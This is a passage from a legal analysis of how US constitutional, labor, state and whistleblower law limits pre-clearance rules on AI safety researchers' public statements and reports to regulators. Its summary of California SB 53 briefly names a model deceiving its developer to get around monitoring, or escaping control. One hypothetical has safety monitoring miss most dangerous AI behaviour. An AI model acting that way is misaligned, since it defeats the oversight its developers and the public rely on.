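The Air Force rule was also much narrower than the example rule. For petitions, it applied on bases, in uniform and in foreign countries, so Glines was free to collect signatures off base in the United States in civilian clothes. Commanders could not block a text merely because it criticized the government, could not interfere with the mail and had to report each refusal to headquarters. The example rule also applies to staff at home and sets no standard for approval. A uniformed AI researcher would therefore need approval to circulate a petition against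 autonomous weapons on base, but the Glines decision would not justify requiring approval for an essay about AI risk in general written off duty.

### Four limits an agency could defend

An agency that gives up the power to refuse clearance can still regulate how its staff speak, and it would have far less to justify under the Pickering/NTEU test. Each of the four rules below seems defensible in a narrow form, but small changes would turn it into a ban.

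An agency decides what its own official position is, so it can forbid staff to present a personal view as that position. The rule is too broad if merely stating one's job counts as speaking for the agency. Readers take a researcher's essay on AI risks seriously partly because the author tests AI systems for a living, and a researcher who must hide that fact loses much of the audience. A rule that treats everything staff say about AI as official is worse, and the immigration judges' policy does roughly this for speech about immigration.

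A one-sentence disclaimer is a small burden, but a long one can crowd out the message. In NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), the Supreme Court blocked a California law requiring certain pregnancy centers to add a 29-word notice to their advertisements, in as many as 13 languages. The Court noted that this would drown out a two-word slogan on a billboard. An agency would make the same mistake if it required a paragraph-long disclaimer in a short social media post, or punished a researcher because a newspaper had cut the disclaimer.

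**No interviews in working hours.** The agency can argue that it pays for its employees' time, though Rosalie Harman gave her television interview on her lunch hour. But many researchers have no fixed hours. If the agency counts them as on duty whenever they might receive a message, the rule bars them from ever speaking to a reporter. The rule is also suspect if staff may take any personal call during the day except one from the press, or if managers overlook interviews that flatter the agency.

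**A short embargo.** An agency could ask staff to wait two working days before publishing unreleased test results, so that it can inform the developer and prepare answers. This is the least neutral of the four limits because it depends on what the text contains, and the agency needs evidence that earlier publication causes harm. The embargo should cover favorable and unfavorable results alike and end on a fixed date. If it lasts "until the evaluation is final," a manager who dislikes a finding can block publication by never finalizing the report. Even two days may be too long if the results bear on a vote or product release the next day.

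Under the narrow versions, the researcher could publish the essay this evening with a disclaimer. The monitoring post would have to wait two working days if it used unreleased results. But the exploit post could also go out after two days, because none of these rules depends on whether a text is dangerous. To stop that post, the agency also needs a rule that openly restricts content, such as the redrafted rule with its short list of technical details.

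### Private platforms and private offices

Forum law has little bearing on most speech by researchers at AI developers, because it classifies government property and the researchers usually speak elsewhere. In Perry, Justice White distinguished an earlier case about a utility company that wanted to discuss public issues in its own billing envelopes, writing that such cases "do not concern access to government property".

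For the same reason, an agency cannot call a researcher's personal LinkedIn page a nonpublic forum to get the lenient standard that applied to the school mailboxes. Government also cannot broadly bar people from such sites. In Packingham v. North Carolina (2017), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media.

The platform may delete the post. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Court treated a platform's choices about what to show in its main feeds as the platform's own protected speech, so a researcher has no First Amendment right to make X or LinkedIn carry an essay. But under Lindke v. Freed (2024), an official who deletes comments or blocks critics on social media acts for the government if the official had authority to speak for it and claimed to be using that authority. If the official's page is open to public comment, a court could treat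 the comment section as a public forum and bar officials from removing a researcher's warning because they disagree with it.

A developer's offices, meeting rooms and internal chat channels are private property, and even California's PruneYard rule does not apply to them. A researcher who stands on the public sidewalk outside with a sign about AI risk is in a traditional public forum, and the police may not remove the sign because of its message. The First Amendment does not stop the company from firing the researcher for it. Workers who want to discuss their working conditions inside the building have to rely on labor law. White noted in Perry that the National Labor Relations Board and the courts had struck down private employers' bans on handing out union literature in nonworking areas during nonworking hours.

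## Labor and free-speech statutes that reach private employers

A researcher fired by a private developer for publishing an unapproved essay needs a statute that forbids the firing. The main federal one is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which covers most private employers whether or not their staff have a union. Connecticut, California and New York have added their own protections. Legislators wrote most of these laws with pay, unions and elections in mind, so they don't clearly cover a warning about a dangerous technology.

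### A letter to a local newspaper

In 2017, nurses at a hospital in Ellsworth, Maine, were in dispute with managers over short staffing. Karen-Jo Young, an activities coordinator who did not belong to the union, wrote to the local newspaper to support them and called the managers out of touch with patient care. The hospital fired her within hours of publication. It cited a pre-clearance rule that barred employees from giving the news media information about the hospital's parent group "without the direct involvement of" the public relations staff or a senior executive.

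In *National Labor Relations Board v. Maine Coast Regional Health Facilities* (2021), the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, upheld an order to reinstate an employee, Young, with back pay. It also upheld the finding that the employer's rule itself was unlawful.

Young won under section 7 of the Act, which protects employees who act together to bargain with their employer or for "other mutual aid or protection". Lawyers call this protected concerted activity, and section 8 forbids employers to interfere with it. Employees cannot sue under these sections. They must file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), whose General Counsel decides whether to prosecute. The usual remedy for an unlawful firing is reinstatement with back pay.

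"Concerted" means that employees act together, or that one of them acts on a concern the group shares. Young had not discussed her letter with anyone. The judges still found it concerted because her colleagues had already made staffing a shared concern, through a petition signed by more than 60 employees and statements in the same newspaper, but they placed the case "at the edge" of the Board's definition. An essay that a researcher publishes alone, on a subject no colleagues have raised with management, probably falls outside that definition.

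Writing to colleagues is not enough either. In May 2026 the Board rejected a claim by Ellen Shen, a software developer whom Apple had fired. She had sent mass emails and Slack messages to coworkers, but they were about her personal issues with management, according to Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Affirms Apple Is Clear of Ex-Developer's Labor Law Charges* (2026). The test may become stricter. In an August memo, *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026), Crystal Carey, General Counsel since January, listed precedents she wants the Board to revisit. They include a 2023 decision that took a generous view of when one worker's complaint counts as concerted.

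### Whether AI risk is a working condition

The phrase "mutual aid or protection" is the greater obstacle for AI researchers. Its meaning comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978). A Texas paper company refused to let employees hand out a union newsletter on its premises because two of the four sections were about politics. One opposed adding the state's "right-to-work" law, which bars compulsory union membership, to the Texas constitution. The other criticized a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. The company argued that the Act covered only disputes over things the company could change.

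The Court disagreed, seven to two. It held that employees may seek help "through channels outside the immediate employee-employer relationship", including from legislators, when they are trying to improve their lot as employees. But Justice Lewis Powell added that the link between an activity and their interests as employees can become so "attenuated" that the Act no longer covers the activity.

In July 2026 the NLRB's legal advisers applied that limit to a technology company. Microsoft had fired two employees who protested on its campus against its cloud computing contracts with the Israeli government. The NLRB's *Microsoft Corporation, 19-CA-364190 (Advice closing email)* (2026) concluded that the firings were lawful. The employees' side had argued that the contracts could damage the company's reputation, which could hurt its finances and therefore employees' pay. The advisers found this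 link too remote. They added that efforts to influence a company's product or managerial direction fall outside the Act, even if they would also affect its finances.

Most warnings about catastrophic AI risk are efforts to influence a product, whereas the Act protects the staff's interests as employees. A researcher could answer that a catastrophe would kill the staff too, but they would face that danger as members of the public.

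In a hospital case, the First Circuit held that Young's remarks about patient safety were protected because patient welfare and working conditions in health care are often "inextricably intertwined". Too few nurses, for example, means worse care and harder shifts. The same can be true for safety teams at an AI developer. If managers halve the time for testing a model, the testers' workload and the danger to the public both increase, and the testers can complain about both.

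A complaint about danger to others must also be about the employees' own working conditions. In Waters of Orchard Park (2004), the Board ruled against two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home. The majority reasoned that the nurses were worried about the residents, not about their own conditions. A researcher who writes only about the danger to humanity is closer to those nurses than to Young.

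Rules about speaking are working conditions too, because breaking them can cost someone a job. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Mikita Balesni wrote that OpenAI said when it dismissed him that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations. OpenAI disputes his account. If several current employees jointly asked for clear rules on such contacts, the Act should protect the request, though not necessarily the contacts themselves.

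Many open letters by AI workers leave this connection out. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that in February 2026 more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed one such letter, supporting Anthropic's limits on the use of AI for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. They clearly acted together, and Eastex allows employees to support the staff of other companies. But they aimed to change what the companies would sell to the government, and the Microsoft memo would put that aim outside the Act. They would have had a much better claim if they had demanded that managers not punish staff who refuse military work.

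Under the Board's 2024 Home Depot decision, a workplace demand need not be a protest's main purpose, as long as it is a real objective. The Microsoft protest failed even that test because its invitation only linked to a toolkit, which linked to an old petition with one demand about employees' safety. National Law Review's *When Is a Protest in the Workplace Not a "Workplace" Protest?* (2026) notes that Carey also wants the Board to overturn Home Depot. The memo is a prosecutor's opinion and does not bind courts, but if the prosecutor declines a case, the Board never hears it.

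### Disloyalty

Employees who act together over working conditions can lose legal protection because of what they tell outsiders. In 1949, technicians at a television station in Charlotte, North Carolina, were in a contract dispute with its owner, the Jefferson Standard Broadcasting Company. They handed out leaflets that criticized the company's programs and asked whether it considered Charlotte a "second-class city", but did not mention the dispute. The company fired ten of them. In the Jefferson Standard case (1953), the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the company, writing that there is "no more elemental cause for discharge of an employee than disloyalty to his employer".

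Courts now protect a statement to outsiders if it indicates that it relates to a dispute between employer and employees and is not so disloyal, reckless or maliciously untrue that it loses protection. The First Circuit thought Young's letter easily met both conditions. The letter mentioned the dispute and discussed only managers' decisions, and its one clear error came from a union official quoted in the newspaper.

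A statement can lose legal protection even if it mentions the labor dispute. In MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB (2017), another appeals court ruled against sandwich-shop workers in Minnesota who wanted paid sick leave. Their posters suggested that customers might be eating sandwiches made by sick staff, and the judges treated this as an attack on the product. A researcher's post arguing that an exhausted test team may have missed a dangerous ability in the company's newest model has much the same structure. The researcher could tone it down, but if the danger is real, the public needs to hear the alarming part.

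Criticism on social media can pass the test when it is about the workplace. *Tips From Apex Ruling On Handling Workers' Public Criticism* (Lawrence-Hardy, Haldar and McClafferty, 2026) describes a data engineer who accused his employer on LinkedIn of cultivating a culture of discrimination. The company demanded that he remove false or disparaging statements, fired him and later sued him for defamation. An NLRB judge found that all three actions violated the Act.

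The Act would treat the three example statements quite differently:

- (a) The essay: probably not protected. One person wrote it, and it concerns a danger to everyone. The answer could change if several colleagues signed it and it also demanded, for instance, more time for safety tests.
- (b) The monitoring post: not protected if it only reports that monitoring is weak. It has a fair chance if the monitoring staff have complained together that there are too few of them, the post makes that complaint, and it leaves out technical secrets.
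- (c) The exploit post: not protected. It has nothing to do with working conditions, and a tribunal would probably call publication reckless while the flaw remains open.

### How the Board judges work rules

An employer can violate the Act just by keeping a rule that discourages protected activity, even if it has never punished anyone under it. This matters because the example rule, besides covering the essay, stops three engineers from telling a reporter that their deadlines leave no time for testing. The Board has changed its test for such rules twice since 2004 and may soon do so again.

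Under Lutheran Heritage (2004), a rule that did not mention protected activity was unlawful if employees would reasonably read it as forbidding that activity, if the employer adopted it in response to union activity, or if the employer had used it against protected activity. In Boeing (2017), a case about a ban on cameras at the company's plants, a Republican majority replaced the first test with one that weighed the rule's effect on employees against the employer's reasons for it. The majority also sorted rules into types that were always, sometimes or never lawful.

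Stericycle (2023), a decision by a Democratic majority, is still the law. The General Counsel must show that a rule, as read by someone who depends on the job, has "a reasonable tendency to chill" employees from using their rights. The Board then presumes that the rule is unlawful unless the employer shows that it serves a legitimate and substantial business interest that no narrower rule would serve.

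The Board has tended to reject blanket bans on talking to the press, whichever party controls it. *When a Leak Becomes a Lifeline* (2021), a paper on media whistleblowing, notes that the three members who ruled for Young in 2020 were all Trump appointees and were following the Board's longstanding position. But employers may decide who speaks for the company. In LA Specialty Produce (2019), the Board upheld a rule that authorized only the president to comment to the media, because it read the rule as covering statements on the company's behalf.

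The example rule would probably fail under Stericycle. A monitoring engineer who needs the job would reasonably read "AI safety" to include complaints about an overloaded monitoring team, and the developer could protect its secrets with a narrower rule.

Carey wants a test that is easier on employers. National Law Review's *NLRB General Counsel Previews New Work Rules Standard* (2026) summarizes a brief she filed in September in a case against the software company Atlassian. The General Counsel would have to show that an "objectively reasonable employee", who does not read every policy with labor law in mind, would take the rule to interfere with protected activity. The Board would then weigh the employer's reasons and could uphold a rule that limits employees' rights somewhat. Carey argues that the current burden on employers is nearly impossible to meet because someone can always imagine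 a slightly narrower rule. That is a fair criticism of a test that requires the narrowest wording. But her test would let an AI developer argue that staff would take "AI safety" to mean technical matters, and engineers who read the term more broadly would keep quiet.

According to the brief, she would accept Atlassian's rule against communications with a negative impact on partners, shareholders or customers, which is about as vague as "may harm the company". She would reject Atlassian's confidentiality rule only because its definition of secrets included information about employees and their pay.

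The Board has had a 3–1 Republican majority since August 2026, which gives it the three votes it traditionally requires to overturn precedent. Stericycle binds the Board until it issues a new decision, according to Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026). In September the majority changed precedent for the first time, on discipline for abusive outbursts. Bass, Berry & Sims' *NLRB Restores Employer-Friendly Discipline Standard For Worker Outbursts* (2026) reports that lawyers for employers expect more changes.

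Even under Stericycle, a researcher may struggle to get a ruling on a rule the company has not yet enforced. According to the law firm Proskauer, Carey told her regional offices in February that they may dismiss charges that challenge only a rule's existence if the parties do not settle. Staff may therefore have to break the rule before anyone will examine it, much like the federal employees in the immigration judges' dispute. Even if the rule proves unlawful, under the Board's Continental Group decision (2011), firing someone for breaking it is illegal only if the conduct was protected or at least touched the concerns behind section 7.

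Employers can also easily fix such a rule. After Young's case began, the hospital group added a sentence exempting communications about labor disputes and other concerted activity that the Act protects. The Board disagreed with its own judge and held that this cured the rule. A developer could add the same sentence to the example rule and still require approval for the essay, though few engineers would know what the sentence exempted.

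The Act has also limited exit agreements. In McLaren Macomb (2023), the Board held that an employer breaks the law merely by offering a severance agreement that requires employees to broadly waive their section 7 rights. OpenAI's lifelong ban on criticism, which the company dropped in 2024, looks like such a waiver for departing employees who were not supervisors. Carey is asking the Board to overrule McLaren Macomb too.

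### Who the Act leaves out

The *National Labor Relations Act* (1935) gives no section 7 rights to supervisors, independent contractors or government employees, so a researcher at a federal testing agency cannot use it. Supervisors are people who can hire, promote, discipline or "responsibly" direct others, or effectively recommend such steps, using independent judgment. Job titles do not determine who is a supervisor. A "research scientist" who assigns work to four engineers and is accountable for the results may be one, while a "lead" who only checks code may not be.

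In NLRB v. Bell Aerospace (1974), the Supreme Court also excluded managers who formulate and carry out company policy. The Act expressly covers professional employees, so expertise alone does not disqualify anyone. But a researcher who helps decide whether a model is safe enough to release might count as a manager, so the people who know most about a developer's decisions are the most likely to fall outside the Act.

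The Act's protection of contract workers depends on whether they are employees or independent contractors. A freelancer paid to attack models is an independent contractor, so the Act does not help if the developer ends the contract over a public statement. Someone who does the same work on a staffing company's payroll is an employee. Fortune reported in 2025 on a complaint by contract staff working on Google's AI, who alleged that their employer had illegally silenced talk about pay. In April 2026 the Board ordered Google and its subcontractor Accenture Flex to bargain as joint employers with a union of writers and design analysts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026). Google can now contest that status in court.

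### Connecticut's free-speech law for private workplaces

Section 31-51q of the Connecticut General Statutes lets employees, including those of private companies, sue an employer that disciplines or dismisses them for exercising free-speech rights under the federal or state constitution. It covers supervisors and employees who act alone. Employees can recover damages, including punitive damages, and attorney's fees. The law does not apply if the speech substantially or materially interfered with the employee's job performance or working relationship with the employer. An employee who sues without substantial justification may have to pay the employer's costs.

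In Cotto v. United Technologies (1999), a worker at an aircraft factory said the company had dismissed him after he declined to display an American flag at his workstation around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. Connecticut's Supreme Court held that the state's free-speech statute covers speech inside a private workplace if the speech is about a matter of public concern. Cotto still lost, because the majority did not think displaying a flag at a workstation would have forced him to declare a belief.

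Schumann v. Dianon Systems (2012) greatly weakened the law's protection for experts. A medical laboratory dismissed Schumann, a pathologist, after he objected to a new diagnostic procedure that he thought could harm patients. A jury found for him, but the state's highest court reversed because he had spoken as part of his job, extending the Garcetti rule to private companies.

Three years later, in Trusz v. UBS Realty Investors, the court restored part of the protection by holding that Garcetti does not apply to claims under the state constitution. Richard Trusz headed a unit that valued property and had told his superiors that valuation errors were misleading investors. Under the ruling, speech that is part of the job can be protected if it concerns serious matters such as official dishonesty, other serious wrongdoing or threats to health and safety, and if the employee speaks responsibly.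 A safety researcher in Connecticut who sends managers a memo about a dangerous model may therefore have more constitutional protection than a federal employee who writes the same memo.

Judges then weigh the employee's interest in speaking against the employer's interests, as in the Pickering test for public employees. This balancing fits companies poorly because a developer may lose sales over a persuasive essay, whereas a public school does not lose customers when a teacher criticizes its budget. If lost revenue counted, the best-argued warnings would be the easiest to punish. Researchers can respond that the statute's exception concerns job performance and working relationships and does not mention revenue.

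A developer that fired someone under the example rule would argue that it punished the missing approval, not the essay. That argument would not help a government employer, which must justify the rule itself under the NTEU burden. Connecticut's courts have applied other public-employee doctrine to companies, so they might apply this one too.

The researcher should win on the essay unless it badly damaged relations at work. The result for the monitoring post would depend on how serious the weakness was and whether the researcher had broken a confidentiality promise. The researcher would lose the balancing test on the exploit post. But the most prominent American developers are based in California, so the statute would help few of their staff.

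### California: working conditions and politics

Section 232.5 of California's Labor Code prohibits employers from requiring employees to keep quiet about working conditions or sign away the right to discuss them, and from punishing employees who do discuss them. The section does not permit employees to disclose trade secrets or other proprietary information. It resembles the National Labor Relations Act but does not require concerted activity or exclude supervisors, so a team leader could rely on it after speaking alone about an understaffed monitoring team. It does not settle whether AI risk is a working condition.

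Sections 1101 and 1102 of the California Labor Code may be more useful. Employers may not adopt rules that forbid employees to take part in politics, or that control or tend to control their political activities. Nor may they use the threat of dismissal to influence those activities. In Gay Law Students Association v. Pacific Telephone (1979), California's Supreme Court held that this protection goes beyond parties and elections. The court treated the struggle for gay people's equal rights as political activity, and defined the term to include espousing a cause and taking some action to get others to accept it.

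Advocacy on AI policy fits that definition well. An essay that urges Congress to license advanced models is clearly political activity. An essay that argues AI may kill everyone but proposes no policy is a less clear case, though anyone who publishes it is presumably trying to persuade the public. The monitoring post mainly reports facts about one company, so the developer would say that it punished a breach of confidence. The exploit post is not political in any ordinary sense.

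These sections also apply to the example rule. Developers lobby on AI legislation, so a manager who must approve every public statement about AI safety decides which employees may write to a newspaper about a pending bill, and could approve only those who agree with the company. Such a rule clearly tends to control political activity. OpenAI's published position that staff may take part in politics in a personal capacity avoids the problem, at least on paper.

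Employers have won when they could point to a nonpolitical reason for a firing. In Couch v. Morgan Stanley (2016), a financial adviser in California lost his job after winning a seat on a county board. The Ninth Circuit accepted that the firm had objected to the demands of holding both positions, not to his politics. A developer could similarly argue that it fired the essay's author for ignoring a neutral approval process. The argument would be weaker than Morgan Stanley's because the approval process screens the political speech itself.

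### New York's narrower protection

Section 201-d of New York's Labor Law forbids employers to punish employees for legal political activities that take place outside working hours, away from the premises and without the employer's equipment. It defines political activities as running for public office, campaigning for a candidate, or taking part in fund-raising for a candidate, a party or a political advocacy group. This definition covers a researcher who raises money for a group that wants stricter AI laws, but not one who writes an essay supporting those laws.

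The section also protects legal recreational activities, including hobbies and reading, so an unpaid blogger might claim that writing about AI is a hobby. Courts have read "recreational" narrowly, and in State v. Wal-Mart (1995) an appeals court held that it did not include dating a coworker. Even a covered activity loses protection if it creates a material conflict with the employer's trade secrets or other business interests. A developer could plausibly claim such a conflict when one of its researchers campaigns against its products.

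### The employers' case

Confidentiality is the employers' best argument, and each of these laws lets them protect some confidential information. Courthouse News reports that the hospital in Maine defended its media rule partly as a way to avoid breaches of medical privacy. A developer similarly has model weights and information about unrepaired flaws to protect. This justifies reviewing the exploit post and some versions of the monitoring post, but not the essay.

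Loyalty is a more contentious reason. An employer pays a researcher partly to make its product succeed, and colleagues may find it hard to work with someone who says publicly that their work could end in disaster. The exception in Connecticut's statute supports the employer here, and so does Jefferson Standard. But the technicians in that case were attacking television programs to gain an advantage in a pay dispute. A researcher's warning serves the public more directly, so treating it as disloyalty seems harder to justify, even though labor law protects it less than a complaint about pay. The argument for loyalty is much stronger for an advocacy group or a newspaper, whose product is its opinions.

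These statutes still let employers control what people say in the company's name. In Ali v. L.A. Focus Publication (2003), an editor said that a California newspaper had fired him for criticizing a member of Congress on the radio. The court distinguished the publisher's control over its paper's contents from any power over what an editor said elsewhere on his own time. A developer can make the same distinction by requiring approval for official statements and a short disclaimer on personal ones.

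## Reports to the authorities without the employer's approval

Even when a private developer can legally fire a researcher for publishing an essay without approval, it often cannot legally fire them for sending a regulator a report without approval. Some laws forbid the retaliation, and a few forbid the pre-clearance rule itself, even if the employer has never enforced it. But each law covers only certain people, subjects and agencies, and legislators wrote most of these laws to catch fraud.

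### The KBR form

When KBR, a Houston engineering company, investigated complaints of misconduct, including possible securities violations, its investigators had the employees they interviewed sign a form. The form prohibited them from discussing the interview or its subject "without the prior authorization of the Law Department". Employees could be fired for unauthorized disclosure. In April 2015, KBR agreed to pay the SEC a $130,000 penalty over this wording. SEC (2015) announced that this was the agency's first case about restrictive language in a confidentiality agreement.

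The SEC relied on Rule 21F-17, which it had adopted in 2011 under the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reform law. The rule appears in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR) as *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. It bars anyone from taking "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It makes an exception for some information that lawyers hold about their clients. Once an employee has contacted the SEC, its staff may talk to that employee without the consent of the company's lawyers.

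The SEC said in *In the Matter of KBR, Inc* (2015) that it knew of no employee whom the form had stopped from reporting, and of no attempt by KBR to enforce it. The approval requirement was a violation in itself, much as New York City's press rule in itself violated the First Amendment in Harman.

KBR settled without admitting or denying the findings. It added a paragraph to the form saying that employees could report possible violations of federal law to any government agency without asking the company's permission or telling it afterwards. It also promised to try to contact US employees who had signed the old version since August 2011.

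KBR kept the rest of the form, so it could still require approval before a witness talked to a newspaper. Under Rule 21F-17, a company can keep a broad pre-clearance rule if it adds a clear exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy contains a similar assurance.

A developer could reasonably say that the example rule does not cover a confidential letter to the SEC, because the letter is not a public statement. But a ban on all "unauthorized disclosure" has the same defect as KBR's form unless it includes an exception for reports to the authorities.

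### Later penalties

The SEC has since applied the rule to other kinds of agreements. In 2016 it fined BlueLinx, a distributor of building materials, $265,000 over severance terms that included a requirement to involve the legal department before disclosing certain information. The security company Brink's paid $400,000 in 2022 over agreements that barred employees from giving confidential information to outsiders without written authorization. Some employees faced $75,000 in damages if they did so. J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million in January 2024 for making clients promise not to volunteer information to the SEC.

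Privately held companies can break the rule too. SEC (2023) reported a $225,000 penalty against Monolith Resources, a privately held energy and technology company in Nebraska. Monolith let departing employees talk to agencies but made some of them give up any whistleblower award. The SEC pays awards of 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million, so employees who give up an award have less reason to risk their careers by reporting.

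Foot Locker, the shoe retailer, used a similar waiver in agreements with about 148 departing employees, including senior executives and finance and legal staff, according to the SEC's *In re Foot Locker* (2026). In May 2026 the company agreed to pay $148,000, or $1,000 per agreement. This was the first such settlement since January 2025 and the first under the SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins, according to the law firm Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026). The firm thinks the figure may become a benchmark. At that rate, a developer with 5,000 unlawful agreements would pay $5 million, which is little for a company that spends billions on computing.

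Enforcement has also slowed. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), written two months before the Foot Locker case, observed that the SEC had de-emphasized cases under Rule 21F-17. Whistleblower awards fell steeply in fiscal year 2025, to $60 million.

A developer might also argue that the SEC's rule exceeds the agency's authority. In the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress forbade employers to retaliate against whistleblowers, but the rule applies to anyone and covers the wording of agreements as well as retaliation. A federal court in New York rejected this argument, National Law Review reported, but few judges have considered it because companies almost always settle. Since Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so a challenge is somewhat more promising than it was when KBR settled.

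### The complaint about OpenAI

In July 2024, anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair about a complaint they had filed over the company's agreements. The letter, summarized in Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*, alleged four kinds of violation:

- Non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
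- Employees had to keep the agreements themselves confidential, although the agreements contained violations.
- Employees had to give up whistleblower awards.

If the whistleblowers described the agreements accurately, the second allegation is nearly identical to the KBR case. Being a private company would not have been a defense, as the Monolith case had shown the year before.

Republican senator Charles Grassley then asked Sam Altman how many requests OpenAI had received from employees since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether the company had allowed each disclosure (Grassley, 2024). A low number would have been hard to interpret, since it could mean that employees had little to report or that they were afraid to ask. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected reports to any government agency, according to Press Herald's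 *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Neither a count of requests nor any SEC action over the agreements appears to be public.

### What changes when a developer lists its shares

Rule 21F-17 already applied to Anthropic before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Now that Anthropic is listed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also applies. The act protects employees of listed companies who report to a federal agency, Congress or a supervisor what they reasonably believe is securities fraud, certain other kinds of fraud, or a breach of SEC rules.

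The option of telling a supervisor matters because the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, as the Supreme Court held in Digital Realty Trust v. Somers (2018). A researcher at an unlisted developer who reports a suspected fraud to a manager and is fired before writing to the SEC has no claim under either law.

Sarbanes-Oxley also makes retaliation easier for employees to prove. Under Murray v. UBS Securities (2024), they must show that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that the employer meant to retaliate. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Employees cannot waive these rights or be forced to arbitrate them, so a company could not use the kind of clause that sent Sarah Wynn-Williams to arbitration. In Lawson v. FMR (2014), the Supreme Court extended the protection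 to employees of a listed company's private contractors, which could help staff of a firm that tests models for Anthropic.

A publicly traded developer also makes regular formal statements to investors, and a weakness in safety can make one of them misleading. Suppose a company tells shareholders that its monitoring reliably catches dangerous behavior by its AI systems, and a researcher knows that it misses most cases. If investors would consider this important, the researcher has a possible securities violation to report. A warning in the company's risk section that safety measures might fail would help its defense, but federal appeals courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened.

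### Handing over trade secrets

A report about an AI system may need to include confidential technical details to be useful. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, nobody is liable under federal or state trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. People may also include trade secrets in a court filing made under seal. Employers must mention this immunity in contracts that govern confidential information, and they cannot recover extra damages or attorney's fees from an employee who was not given this notice. Contractors and consultants count as employees under the notice rule.

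The act's immunity has two gaps. A developer that sues for breach of a nondisclosure agreement is not using trade secret law, so the researcher may have to argue that enforcing the agreement would violate public policy. The immunity also doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law, so a researcher who sends an agency secret test results showing that a legal product is dangerous needs protection from another law.

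The immunity may not end a lawsuit quickly. In Unum Group v. Loftus (2016), an insurer sued an employee who had taken documents from the office and given them to his lawyer. The judge refused to dismiss the case because the record did not yet show what the documents contained or whether he meant to use them only to report a violation. A researcher is safer taking only the documents needed to support a report.

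### Developers with federal contracts

Since 2015, Congress has used its spending laws to limit pre-clearance rules. Agencies may not contract with a company that makes its employees or subcontractors sign confidentiality agreements restricting them from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to investigators, such as an agency's inspector general. Procurement regulations put this limit into a standard contract clause. The clause does not affect Standard Form 312 or the other secrecy forms for classified information.

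This covers a narrower range of subjects than most safety warnings do. A researcher could use it to report that a developer sold the Pentagon a monitoring system it knew did not work, because that may be fraud. It does not cover a warning that the same company's consumer model is dangerous.

Two broader statutes, one for the military and NASA and one for most civilian agencies, protect contractors' employees from retaliation. They cover reports of gross mismanagement or lawbreaking connected with a contract, and reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The wording does not require the danger to come from the contract, although a developer would argue that Congress meant it to. If courts follow the wording, staff of any developer with a federal contract could report a dangerous commercial model to Congress or an inspector general. Employees cannot waive these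 rights. The civilian statute exempts the intelligence agencies.

Sometimes a government official, rather than the company, initiates retaliation. The Congressional Record shows that the Senate took up S. 874, a bill to protect contractors when a federal employee orders the reprisal. Under the bill, a researcher whose company retaliated under pressure from an official would have a statutory argument in addition to the difficult constitutional ones.

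### California's SB 53

In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo and the other signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of lawbreaking, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, partly addressed this complaint. It requires companies that train the largest models to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and it adds a chapter on whistleblowers to the state's labor code. The law's text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53* (2025).

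The labor chapter limits pre-clearance rules directly. A developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making certain reports, and it may not retaliate for them. The limits on who is covered, and for what, are tight:

- **The developer** must have trained a model, or begun to train one, using more than 10^26 computing operations.
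- **A covered employee** is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These include deaths caused by loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.
- **The recipient** must be the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem.
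- **The subject** must be a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act's rules on transparency.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or escape its developer's or user's control. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses such a danger.

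A rule requiring approval should count as one that "prevents" reports, at least until the approver agrees. Legislators instructed courts to read the act liberally. A rule that only requires staff to notify the company is less clearly unlawful under the act because it doesn't delay reports, but the SEC's broader word "impede" would probably cover it.

A covered employee who shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal wins unless the developer proves by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Judges can award attorney's fees and order temporary relief, and they must consider whether colleagues will be afraid to report. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who reports, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

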